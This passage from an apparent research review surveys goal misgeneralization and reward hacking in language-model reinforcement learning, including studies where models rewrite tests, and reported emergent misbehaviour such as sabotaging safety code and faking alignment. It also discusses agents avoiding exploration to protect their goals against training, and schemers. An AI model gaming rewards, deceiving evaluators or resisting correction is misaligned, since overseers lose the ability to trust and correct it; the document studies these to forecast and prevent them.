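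The particular colours and shapes also matter. A yellow object is bright in two colour grids, whereas a red or blue object is bright in only one. A black object looks like a wall unless the agent uses its shape, so the training mazes with black goals favoured shape over colour. This raises the average influence of shape in Brown and Young's results. Some shapes were also less salient than some colours. For example, the diamond was less salient than red. Comparing colour with shape in general may therefore be too broad, and a result for a yellow line may not apply to a red cross.

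Brown and Young attribute their result to a known shape bias in convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images. The studies they cite suggest that this bias depends heavily on training. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found it in networks trained to label photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and they attribute it partly to the labels. Across 15 seeds, the networks matched objects by shape rather than colour in 63 percent of tests on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points despite nearly identical accuracy. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) produced a shape bias by training networks on categories defined by shape. Networks trained on categories defined by colour developed a colour bias instead, and needed less data to do so.

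An experiment with reinforcement learning agents supports the same view. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) taught agents in a simulated room to find the object that a word named. One made-up word always referred to a black pencil, and no other object in training was black or a pencil. The agents then had to apply that word to either a pencil of another colour or a different black object. Agents trained on eight shape words and eight colour words favoured the black object. A clear shape bias developed only in agents trained on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that balanced training favours colour because agents can get it directly from the image but have to work out shape.

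Image classifiers also tend to rely on colour when several features predict the label equally well. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), an object's colour, shape, size and orientation were equally predictive, and three types of network relied mainly on colour, consistently across ten initializations. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) likewise found that networks relied more on colour than on shape, and more on shape than on texture. Before any training, colour was also the easiest of the three for a simple decoder to read from the network, and texture was the hardest. In some cases, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better, so salience can matter even when the features are not equally predictive. This fits the cheese experiments, where displaying the dish in more grids made misgeneralization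 more likely at the same mix of levels.

Brown and Young's agents started from random weights, with no earlier training on shape labels, so the ImageNet results don't explain their preference for shape. The networks differed between the maze studies, but none of these studies changed only the network while keeping the mazes and objects the same. It would take little compute to test whether initial salience explains Brown and Young's ranking by measuring how easily a decoder can read crosses, rings and colours from their untrained network.

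Such preferences have two broader explanations. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) conjectures that agents tend to adopt the simplest goal that fits training, because more settings of the network's parameters produce it. Scimeca and colleagues found support for this in classifiers, where solutions based on preferred features took up a much larger volume of parameter space. A commenter on the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Blocking supports this view, because agents with the same network and the same final goal learned different preferences depending on their earlier training. The two explanations are compatible, since a network may tend to find a feature earlier when more solutions use it.

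### What a coverage measure can say about a tie

The proposed measure K is the share of training time in which two goals require different actions and the agent tries both. In the yellow-line mazes, K would correctly show that training doesn't separate "reach yellow things" from "reach lines". It is zero for every agent because the only object in training is a yellow line. But agents trained with different seeds preferred different objects, and K couldn't have predicted which agent would prefer which object because it was the same for all of them.

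Training order causes a similar problem. Two agents can train on the same mazes in the same proportions but in a different order. The agent that trains on red diamonds before red crosses will probably value crosses less than the agent that trains on crosses first. A measure that adds up experience over the whole run can't detect this difference. Latent policy gradients can, because they combine the training history with estimates of salience. Those estimates come from observing many agents in environments that separate the features, so the designer still has to test the features after training.

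A list of tied goals leaves out any goal that the designer didn't consider as a candidate. For example, a designer could separate lines from yellow objects by adding unrewarded yellow gems to some of the training mazes, which would raise K for that pair above zero. But the gems and the line would both be bright in the red grid and in the green one, so the agent could still rely on either grid. Few designers would have thought to include that choice among the candidate goals.

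## Language-model training runs and forecasts of reward hacking

Latent policy gradients used the list of goals an agent had trained on to predict which objects it would prefer. Researchers who train language models have begun to make similar forecasts of whether and when a model will start exploiting a flaw in its reward. Because the reward in these training runs is flawed, they concern reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization. They are still useful evidence because they directly test whether training conditions predict what a model learns.

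### Exploration by sampling

An untrained mouse moves more or less at random, so it eventually tries every short sequence of moves. Random exploration would not work for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 possible 20-token responses, nearly all of them gibberish. But pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, has already made some responses likely. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt, such as a programming problem, and explores by sampling several responses according to how likely it considers them. The prompts correspond to levels, and the sampled responses determine state coverage.

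Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an on-policy method that compares responses to the same prompt. Each response gets the score

a = (q − μ) / σ

where q is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and responses with negative scores less likely. If every response in the group earns the same reward, q equals μ for all of them and every score is zero. The group then gives no signal, whether the model failed every time or succeeded every time.

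Suppose an exploit appears in 1 of every 1,000 responses. A group of 16 responses to one prompt contains it with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6 percent, and a group of 64 with probability 6.2 percent. Over 100 prompts, the chance of sampling it at least once is about 80 percent with groups of 16 and over 99 percent with groups of 64. A designer who read a few dozen responses before training would probably not see the exploit, even though the model would probably sample it early in training.

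The exploit's score depends on the other responses in the group. If the exploit earns a reward of 1 and the other 15 responses earn 0, its score is 3.9. If eight of the others solve the problem legitimately and also earn 1, the exploit and each legitimate solution score 0.9. If all 15 are legitimate solutions, the exploit scores 0. A rare exploit is therefore reinforced most on prompts the model can't otherwise solve.

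### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of what a model can find by sampling. It compares the pretrained model π̂ with a policy π that responds well:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt and y is a response sampled from π. The coverage profile is the share of π's responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under π, so a lower value means better coverage.

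For example, suppose a good policy solves a problem in two ways, each half of the time. The model writes one solution with probability 0.05 and the other with probability 0.0005, so the ratios are 10 and 1,000. At N = 100 the coverage profile is 0.5, because only the rare solution has a ratio above 100. In 100 samples, the model has a 99 percent chance of producing the common solution but only a 5 percent chance of producing the rare one. At N = 2,000 the profile is 0, because both ratios are below 2,000. Unlike concentrability, the coverage profile depends on how many samples the designer can draw.

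Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

They also show why KL divergence, the usual measure of pretraining, is a poor substitute for the coverage profile. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can improve while the rare, badly covered responses get worse. This happened in their experiments on a graph reasoning task, where the coverage profile predicted success with many samples better than KL divergence did. KL divergence can be used to bound the coverage profile, but the bound is often useless. With a divergence of 5, guaranteeing a profile of at most 0.1 would take about 10^22 samples.

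Another drawback of the coverage profile is that calculating it requires the probabilities under π, which a designer seldom knows. But the definition allows π to be any policy, including one that nobody wants. If π always exploits a flaw in the reward, the same formula measures how easily the model could discover that flaw.

### Behaviours that a sparse reward could not teach

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the idea by training models to produce a particular film quotation. The reward was sparse, meaning a response earned it only if it contained the whole quotation. The table shows how often four unmodified models produced the quotation before and after training.

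| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. When Clay and colleagues first used supervised training to get the models to produce the quotation in 8 to 43 percent of responses, reinforcement learning raised every model above 92 percent. Models they trained to avoid the quotation never learned it. Because the researchers changed the starting probability themselves, these results are good evidence that this probability caused the difference.

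Coverage of the complete answer matters less if the reward gives partial credit. With a reward for coming closer to the quotation, letter by letter, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 percent instead of 10. On a competition mathematics problem, another model started at 3.9 percent. It reached 10 percent with a sparse reward and 92 percent when a second model gave credit for each correct step. The stepwise reward was unusually good because its designers wrote it for a single problem whose solution they knew.

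The mathematics model and Qwen2-7B had almost the same starting rates, yet under a sparse reward one stalled at 10 percent and the other reached nearly 100 percent. The tasks differed, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that the starting rate alone predicts the outcome.

Qu (2026) found in *Primitives and Paths* that a model can have all the skills for a task and still fail to learn it. The task was to apply two operations in sequence to a five-digit string. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. After supervised training on each operation separately, three small models performed both almost perfectly. None of them solved any of 150 test problems that combined the operations, even with 64 tries at each. The models were then trained by reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. Two learned nothing from it, while the third, Gemma-3-1B,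 solved about 48 percent of the test problems afterward.

The difference came from rare successes on the 2,000 training prompts. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of them at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning. This could be as few as six successes in 128,000 responses, or about one in 21,000. Sampling on the test problems did not reveal these successes. A designer who looked for an exploit only on test prompts could miss it in the same way, so anyone forecasting what a model will discover should sample from the prompts it will train on.

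### Which models found a hack by themselves

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for measuring reward hacking exactly. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit two files, one with the problem and a blank for the expression, and one with the test. The training reward is 1 if the test passes, even if the model has rewritten the test or changed the target. A true reward, which training never uses, checks the expression against the original problem.

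When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six improved at the actual task, although the same loophole was open to them throughout.

The researchers then took models that had not hacked and, before reinforcement learning, gave them supervised training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, unknowingly including about 190 (1.2 percent) in which o4-mini cheated. The models still hardly ever hacked immediately after this stage. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B soon began to hack, and their hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90 percent. Llama3.1-8B almost never hacked even after seeing the examples, and two smaller models' hacking rates stayed below 20 percent.

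A control run makes it fairly clear that the cheating examples caused the hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, raising the share of cheating examples from 5 to 10 or 20 percent made hacking start earlier in all three small models. In one of them, the final hacking rate was about 80 percent whatever the share, so the share affected only how soon the model reached that rate.

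The examples may also have determined the kind of hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its hack through reinforcement learning alone, always hacked by changing the target to match an expression it could compute, and never edited the test file. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test so that it passed automatically. This fits the idea that a model amplifies whichever exploit it samples, but the two models also differ in size. A fairer comparison would give the same model examples of different hacks.

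### Starting frequency and the speed of takeover

If a model can sample an exploit at all, how often it does so at the start of training might predict how soon the exploit takes over. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes a way to study this that takes little compute. Researchers at Prime Intellect asked Llama 3.2-1B, a small model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for including a certain word. They used a different word in each run.

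| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |

The order is exactly as expected from the starting frequencies. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, since even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent of stories by step 100.

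This seems to conflict with the finding that Qwen2-1.5B barely learned a quotation it produced in 0.31 percent of responses, but the tasks were very different. "Tuesday" is a single word that can go almost anywhere, whereas the quotation is a string of 14 words that the model must reproduce exactly. With 128 stories per training step, a share of 0.16 percent also means one story with "Tuesday" about every five steps, which is rare but can still be enough to learn from. Prime Intellect tested nothing rarer than that. The three lowest percentages match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. If that is where they come from, the true frequencies are quite uncertain, and the claim that no rarity is safe goes beyond the data. The experiments with the quotation suggest that a model would not learn a behaviour it never samples.

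Prime Intellect's researchers also varied the difficulty of the visible task while holding the hidden word constant. The reward was now a weighted sum of a score for following writing instructions and a bonus for the word "silver". The word took over soonest, after 38 steps, when the model had to follow every instruction to score anything and almost never managed it. It took 47 to 51 steps when the visible task was so easy that the model always got full marks, and 58 to 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at the task. The formula for the GRPO score would predict this, because when all responses get the same mark for the visible task, the hidden word is the only difference left to learn from.

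Difficulty has a similar effect even without any training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, let finished models play text games with the solution hidden in a file. Most models cheated more often as the games got harder. When a model played ten games of *Wordle* in a row and remembered the earlier ones, it often took several games to discover the hack, then nearly always used it again.

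The timing of reward hacking also depends on how well the exploit fits with doing the task properly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on scores from an AI judge and added a known bias to the judge, such as a preference for certain words or for answers that praise themselves. For each bias, they calculated the odds ratio between the favoured feature and success during the first 60 steps. The ratio is 1 if there is no association and below 1 if the feature is associated with failure. In their instruction-following runs, hacking began later when the ratio was lower, at step 116 for a ratio of 1.09, step 301 for 0.86 and step 478 for 0.53. Three runs on medical questions showed the same order.

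Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task also reinforces features that accompany success, so the model samples them more often. That would give an exploit extra coverage before its own reward has any effect. Six runs can't establish this, but the model first adopted the exploits that coincided most with success, which fits the general definition of a proxy. Even after the model had discovered an exploit, hacking spread more slowly when the judge favoured a rigid format, which the model could produce only 66 percent of the time even when asked.

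### SimHack: forecasting the onset before training

The most direct test of whether reward hacking can be forecast is the simulator in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). It is designed to predict when hacking would become dominant in a planned training run, without carrying out the run. *SimHack* defines this onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks.

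The data come from 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, with two sizes of the Qwen3 model and 33 recipes. A recipe is the combination of starting model, prompt order, learning rate, number of attempts per prompt and other settings. The runs produced more than 19.3 million responses. In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function. A model could write its own version of run_tests() and earn full reward with a wrong answer. In the remaining runs, it could earn full reward by memorizing the example tests in the prompt.

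The starting rate of hacking did not determine the onset. One model hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach the threshold. Runs from the same starting model also differed widely when Deng and colleagues changed the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of attempts per prompt. This variation is compatible with the orderly results for "Tuesday" and "ocean", because only the word changed between those runs.

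SimHack replaces the network with a short list of probabilities for each prompt. It works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to every training prompt from the model before training. Estimate the probability that a response to each prompt is correct, a hack or something else.
2. Follow the planned recipe to choose the prompts for the next training step, and draw the results of the attempts at random from these probabilities.
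3. Score each simulated attempt against the others for the same prompt, using the GRPO formula.
4. Use the scores of the correct attempts and hacks to update the probabilities for all prompts, including those not chosen in this step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the planned run, and record when hacking reaches half of the attempts.
6. Run the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of likely onsets.

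The update works on logits, the logarithms of each behaviour's probability relative to "something else". Leaving out a smoothing term, it is

Δ_new = Δ + η · (A · Δ + b)

where Δ is how far training has shifted a logit so far and η is the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the existing shift, and b adds a new one. Both depend on the scores in the current step and on numbers that Deng and colleagues fitted to a few real runs. These numbers describe how much a rewarded hack on one prompt encourages hacking on another.

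The logarithm helps explain why rarity delays an exploit without stopping it. Suppose the model solves a prompt correctly 20 percent of the time and hacks 1 percent of the time. For hacks to make up half of its responses, the hacking logit has to rise by about 4.6, assuming the logit for correct solutions doesn't change. If the model hacks only 0.1 percent of the time, the logit has to rise by about 6.9. A hack that is ten times rarer therefore needs an increase only about 50 percent larger, although it may also take longer to first appear.

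In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe. They then used it to predict the results of eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model, and ran each recipe ten times to check. For comparison, they also used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five. The table shows the relative error in the median onset.

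| Target recipe | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Prompts with most hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Prompts with most hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 attempts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
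| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The rank correlation between SimHack's predicted onsets and the actual onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. SimHack did better mainly because real onsets vary so much that five runs give a poor estimate of the median. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less compute than three runs of the larger model.

The zero error on the last recipe probably makes both methods look more accurate than they are. If hacking never takes over, Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset, so a simulator gets a perfect score by predicting no takeover. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9 percent, which is still a good result for a simulator given data from only one recipe and a smaller model.

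They also used SimHack to choose prompt orders. Four orders that they designed by hand and selected with the simulator delayed the onset of hacking in real training by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary orders. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before the onset. Putting easy prompts first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many other orders did, possibly because the hard prompts then come late and close together, when the model has few honest solutions to compete with its hacks. More attempts per prompt could also bring the onset forward, presumably because wider exploration lets the model sample a rare hack sooner.

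SimHack accounts for much of what the simple coverage measures leave out, including the order of experience, its weight in the updates and its effect on other prompts. The bound in *Correlated Proxies*, by contrast, gives an upper limit on the harm a given departure from familiar behaviour can do, but doesn't predict when the departure will happen. However, SimHack requires the target run to draw on the same pool of prompts as the earlier runs. It also requires the designer to know the loophole well enough to label every hack, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has thought of.

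### Warning signs during a run

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for early signs of reward hacking in the model itself. They define PRIME as a learned ability to tell whether a solution is correct, predict whether the reward will accept it, and find ways to exploit the difference. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a faulty test program that had three known exploits. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the faulty tests but failed the real ones, and asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three answers got at least a 4.

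This score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25 percent in two consecutive checks, began about 40 steps later. The score also provided information beyond the current hacking rate. Among checkpoints where the model hacked in less than 5 percent of attempts, those with high scores averaged a 37 percent hacking rate 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores. However, the 40-step lead depends partly on the 0.35 threshold, which Beigi and colleagues call descriptive. A designer with a new environment wouldn't know in advance which threshold to use.

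SimHack forecasts a run before it starts, whereas the PRIME score needs checkpoints from the run in progress. The score could still help in deciding when to stop a run, but it may measure something other than the tendency to hack. After Beigi and colleagues switched to a correct reward at step 180, the model mostly stopped using the exploits but could still recognize them. The hacking rate fell from 40 percent to 3 percent, while the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought the faulty reward back 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

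A high score is therefore best interpreted as a sign that the model knows the reward's flaws, which it could know while pursuing almost any goal, including the intended one. Removing the matching patterns from the network's internal activity lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding ability, so the model seems to use this knowledge when it hacks. But the removal also increased ordinary failures on the faulty tests.

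### From one exploit to a wider objective

A model that has learned to rewrite run_tests() may have learned only that, or it may have learned to make tests pass by any available means, or to seek reward itself, which theorists have studied with a toy model. All three would produce the same hacks on the training prompts. SimHack counts all three in one category, so even a perfect forecast of when hacking begins would not show which one the model had learned. As with the yellow line, telling them apart requires new situations in which they lead to different behaviour.

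Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, showing them some of the tests and hiding the rest. Another model then judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. Training on Countdown-Code raised the cheating rate from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B shows the effect of reinforcement learning most clearly, because its rate was still 3 percent after supervised training and rose to 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

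Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had cheated on Countdown-Code by rewriting the test file, but cheating on HumanEval mostly meant writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into the program. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models learned a general disposition to exploit imperfect rewards. The results count against the narrowest interpretation, that the models had learned only to edit one file. But HumanEval is also a coding task with visible tests, and the prompts had the same structure as in training. An objective of making the visible tests pass would explain all of these results without any wider objective.

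*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives evidence that learning to hack can lead to wider misbehaviour. The researchers trained models on documents describing ways to hack, then on real coding environments where those hacks worked. The documents made the models more likely to sample a hack, much as o4-mini's cheating examples did. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, the models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Such misbehaviour did not increase in a comparison run that penalized hacking, so the hacking itself seems to have caused it.

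This is harder to explain as a rule about tests, because some of the misbehaviour occurred in conversations with no test to pass. The pursuit of reward doesn't seem to explain it either, since helping a malicious user earned the models no reward. Perhaps a model that repeatedly does what its pretraining text describes as cheating comes to act more generally like someone who cheats. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the models kept hacking but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour, which supports this explanation.

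Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open-weight models. They consistently got reward hacking, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems rarely produced hacking in Qwen 3 models. After supervised training on hacks, a Qwen 3 model and one of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models could find new exploits about equally well when asked to, but the GPT-OSS model was much more likely to use them without being asked.

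Beigi and colleagues found that the PRIME score tracked wider misbehaviour. Across checkpoints, it explained 77 percent of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, and it rose about 45 steps before the rate of those answers did. Both the score and the rate climb during training, so much of the correlation could come from that shared trend. The score might predict little about a model trained under other conditions. In Anthropic's experiment, changing only what the instructions said about hacking greatly affected how far the misbehaviour spread. The models hacked as much as before, so a forecast based on the hacking rate would have been the same in both cases.

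## Arguments about whether wide exploration favours the intended goal or reward itself

Training on mazes with the cheese away from the corner weakens the goal "go to the corner", because a mouse that follows this goal earns less reward in those mazes, but it doesn't weaken "get as much reward as possible". If the reward is correct, a mouse with that goal fetches the cheese in every training maze. Getting reward and getting the cheese never require different actions in these mazes, so the proposed measure K is zero for this pair, however many such mazes the designer adds.

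Pursuing cheese and pursuing reward lead to different behaviour only where the reward stops tracking the cheese, as with the faulty sensor that fires when the mouse leans on a certain wall. Only a mouse that pursues reward has a reason to lean on that wall. Leaning on it is rewarded, so training in such a maze favours the goal of reward over the intended goal of cheese.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the process that scores its outputs (the grader) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The standard remedy for a proxy goal is to add training inputs on which the proxy fails. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those inputs too, so training cannot penalize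 it.

The mice in the earlier experiments probably couldn't have learned such a goal, because nothing in their input showed how the reward was calculated. A language model has read about reinforcement learning and often sees signs of a grader, such as a set of tests, so it could at least learn this goal.

### Honest answers and approved answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a version of this problem arises for systems that answer questions. In one example, developers train a system to report whether a piece of code is correct, using an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would conclude. Both would score perfectly in training. The two differ only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the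 developers most need the system's help.

The proof represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which, including the agent's answers and its reward. An answer is honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. The theorem has three main conditions:

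1. The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations.
3. The training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally throughout training.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, because both are optimal in every training situation. The two behave differently once the evaluator makes a mistake. Friedl and colleagues derive the possibility that training produces either agent from a lemma about any two goals with the same optimal policies in training, so the lemma also covers the mouse that always finds its cheese in the corner.

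The theorem depends mostly on the third condition. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, it proves that a bad outcome is possible but gives no probability for it, so a training method with an inductive bias towards honest answers could avoid that outcome most of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that choose between agents by inspecting their internal computations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback of that kind.

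Wider coverage doesn't help much here. The two agents still give the same answers on added programs that the engineer labels correctly, and the reward favours the simulator on those the engineer mislabels. For example, if the engineer mislabels 30 programs out of 1,000, an honest system that finds every bug scores 970 and a simulator scores 1,000. In a second theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every optimal agent is the simulator.

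Developers could instead plant bugs in the programs, so that they know the right label even where the engineer would miss the bug. This penalizes a system that imitates the engineer. But the developers are now the evaluator, and a system that says whatever they will mark as right fits the new data perfectly. Each improvement in evaluation rules out imitating the worse evaluator, but still allows imitating the better one. This is still progress, because the better evaluator makes fewer mistakes for the system to imitate.

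### Why an agent might never learn to want reward

A goal can fit all of training without the agent adopting it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents probably won't make reward their main goal. The essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent trained this way can earn reward for a long time without any of those computations being about reward.

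Turner's example is a robot that puts trash in a bin, after which a person presses a button to reward it. While the robot works, its network processes information about trash and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find trash and put it away. Later the robot may come to understand that the button produces the reward. It still has no reason to seize the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to choose actions in order to get the button pressed. Turner asks why anyone would expect an early agent working in a blue room to think "putting trash away leads to reward" any more than "putting trash away leads to the wall being blue".

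Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward, and replies that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. This is the same kind of tie as in the yellow-line experiments, so selection alone gives no reason to expect either reward-seeking or pursuit of the intended goal.

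Theorems that guarantee a learning algorithm will converge to the policy with the highest return generally assume that the algorithm takes every state and action into account. Turner points out that a real agent trying every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so practical agents don't explore this way and the guarantees don't apply.

In an example from the discussion of his essay, an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for getting a raspberry faces a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent learns only from its own episodes and never goes to the blueberry, the larger reward has no effect on it. Suppose it would reach the blueberry by accident in one episode in a million. The blueberry then adds only 0.0001 to its average return, and a run of 10,000 episodes has about a 1 percent chance of including it even once, so the agent will almost certainly keep seeking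 raspberries. Poor exploration has then preserved a proxy if the designer wanted the agent to get the blueberry, but it has protected the intended goal if the blueberry was a flaw in the reward.

### Agents that avoid changing their own goals

Commenters on the essay extended this argument to an agent that understands its own training. Such an agent might predict that eating the blueberry would strengthen its tendency to seek blueberries, and that it would then collect fewer raspberries. That would give it a reason to avoid the blueberry, much as people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to come to crave them. Because the agent would be avoiding the blueberry deliberately, more training wouldn't necessarily lead it to try one.

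An agent that deliberately avoids exploring some situations could preserve a good goal or a bad one. If it learns early to complete its tasks, then avoids situations where it could earn reward without completing them, it might keep that goal even though its reward is flawed. But an agent that had learned a proxy goal would have the same reason to avoid situations that could correct that goal. Researchers have studied whether language models can influence their own training by limiting what they explore.

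One objection is that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the reward of 100. In a system such as EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment, a high predicted reward raises the estimated value of the path leading to it, so a critic expects such a system to go for the blueberry. Defenders reply that an agent acts on its learned values, which can differ from the reward it predicts. Nobody in the exchange reported running the experiment.

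One can also argue that a reflective raspberry-seeker would eat the blueberry to protect its goal. If training strengthens the whole line of reasoning, "get blueberries now so that I can get raspberries later", the agent keeps its goal by earning as much reward as it can. If training mainly strengthens the habit of eating blueberries, following the same plan would gradually replace the goal. The right strategy therefore depends on how the algorithm assigns credit, which an agent could misjudge.

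The most serious reply is that ordinary exploration is usually enough to reach situations where reward and the intended task differ. When people rate a model's answers, an answer written to please the rater can often score slightly higher than one written to be correct. The model will sample some of these answers by chance, and training will then make them more likely. Observed cases of reward hacking support this reply, since training often amplified a shortcut after the model sampled it, but they don't establish that the models learned to pursue reward in general.

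The argument from incomplete exploration is therefore stronger for extreme shortcuts, such as taking control of the reward system, which a model may never try, than for everyday ones, which it can hardly avoid. Turner advises keeping the button out of the robot's reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. He also expects capable agents to place some value on reward, though less than on other things. In a later review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi endorses its basic point but considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely, and cites a language model that hacked unit tests.

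### Three families of motivation that fit training equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) tries to fit these positions into a single framework. It describes an AI in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. To estimate how strongly training favours a motivation, one draws a causal graph from the AI's actions, through the reward, to the motivation's influence after deployment, and checks whether pursuing that outcome also leads to high reward.

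The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model. Three families of motivation can earn the maximum:

- **Fitness-seekers** pursue reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as having influence after deployment.
- **Schemers** have some long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and earn high reward because this gets them deployed, where they can gain power to pursue it.
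- **Kludges** combine narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, which together produce the rewarded behaviour.

If the reward were perfect, the intended motivation would also earn the maximum. But if 3 tests in 100 are wrong, an agent that only wants to write correct code passes 97, while an agent from any of the three families can pass all 100. More exploration coverage then works against the intended goal, as it can whenever the reward is flawed.

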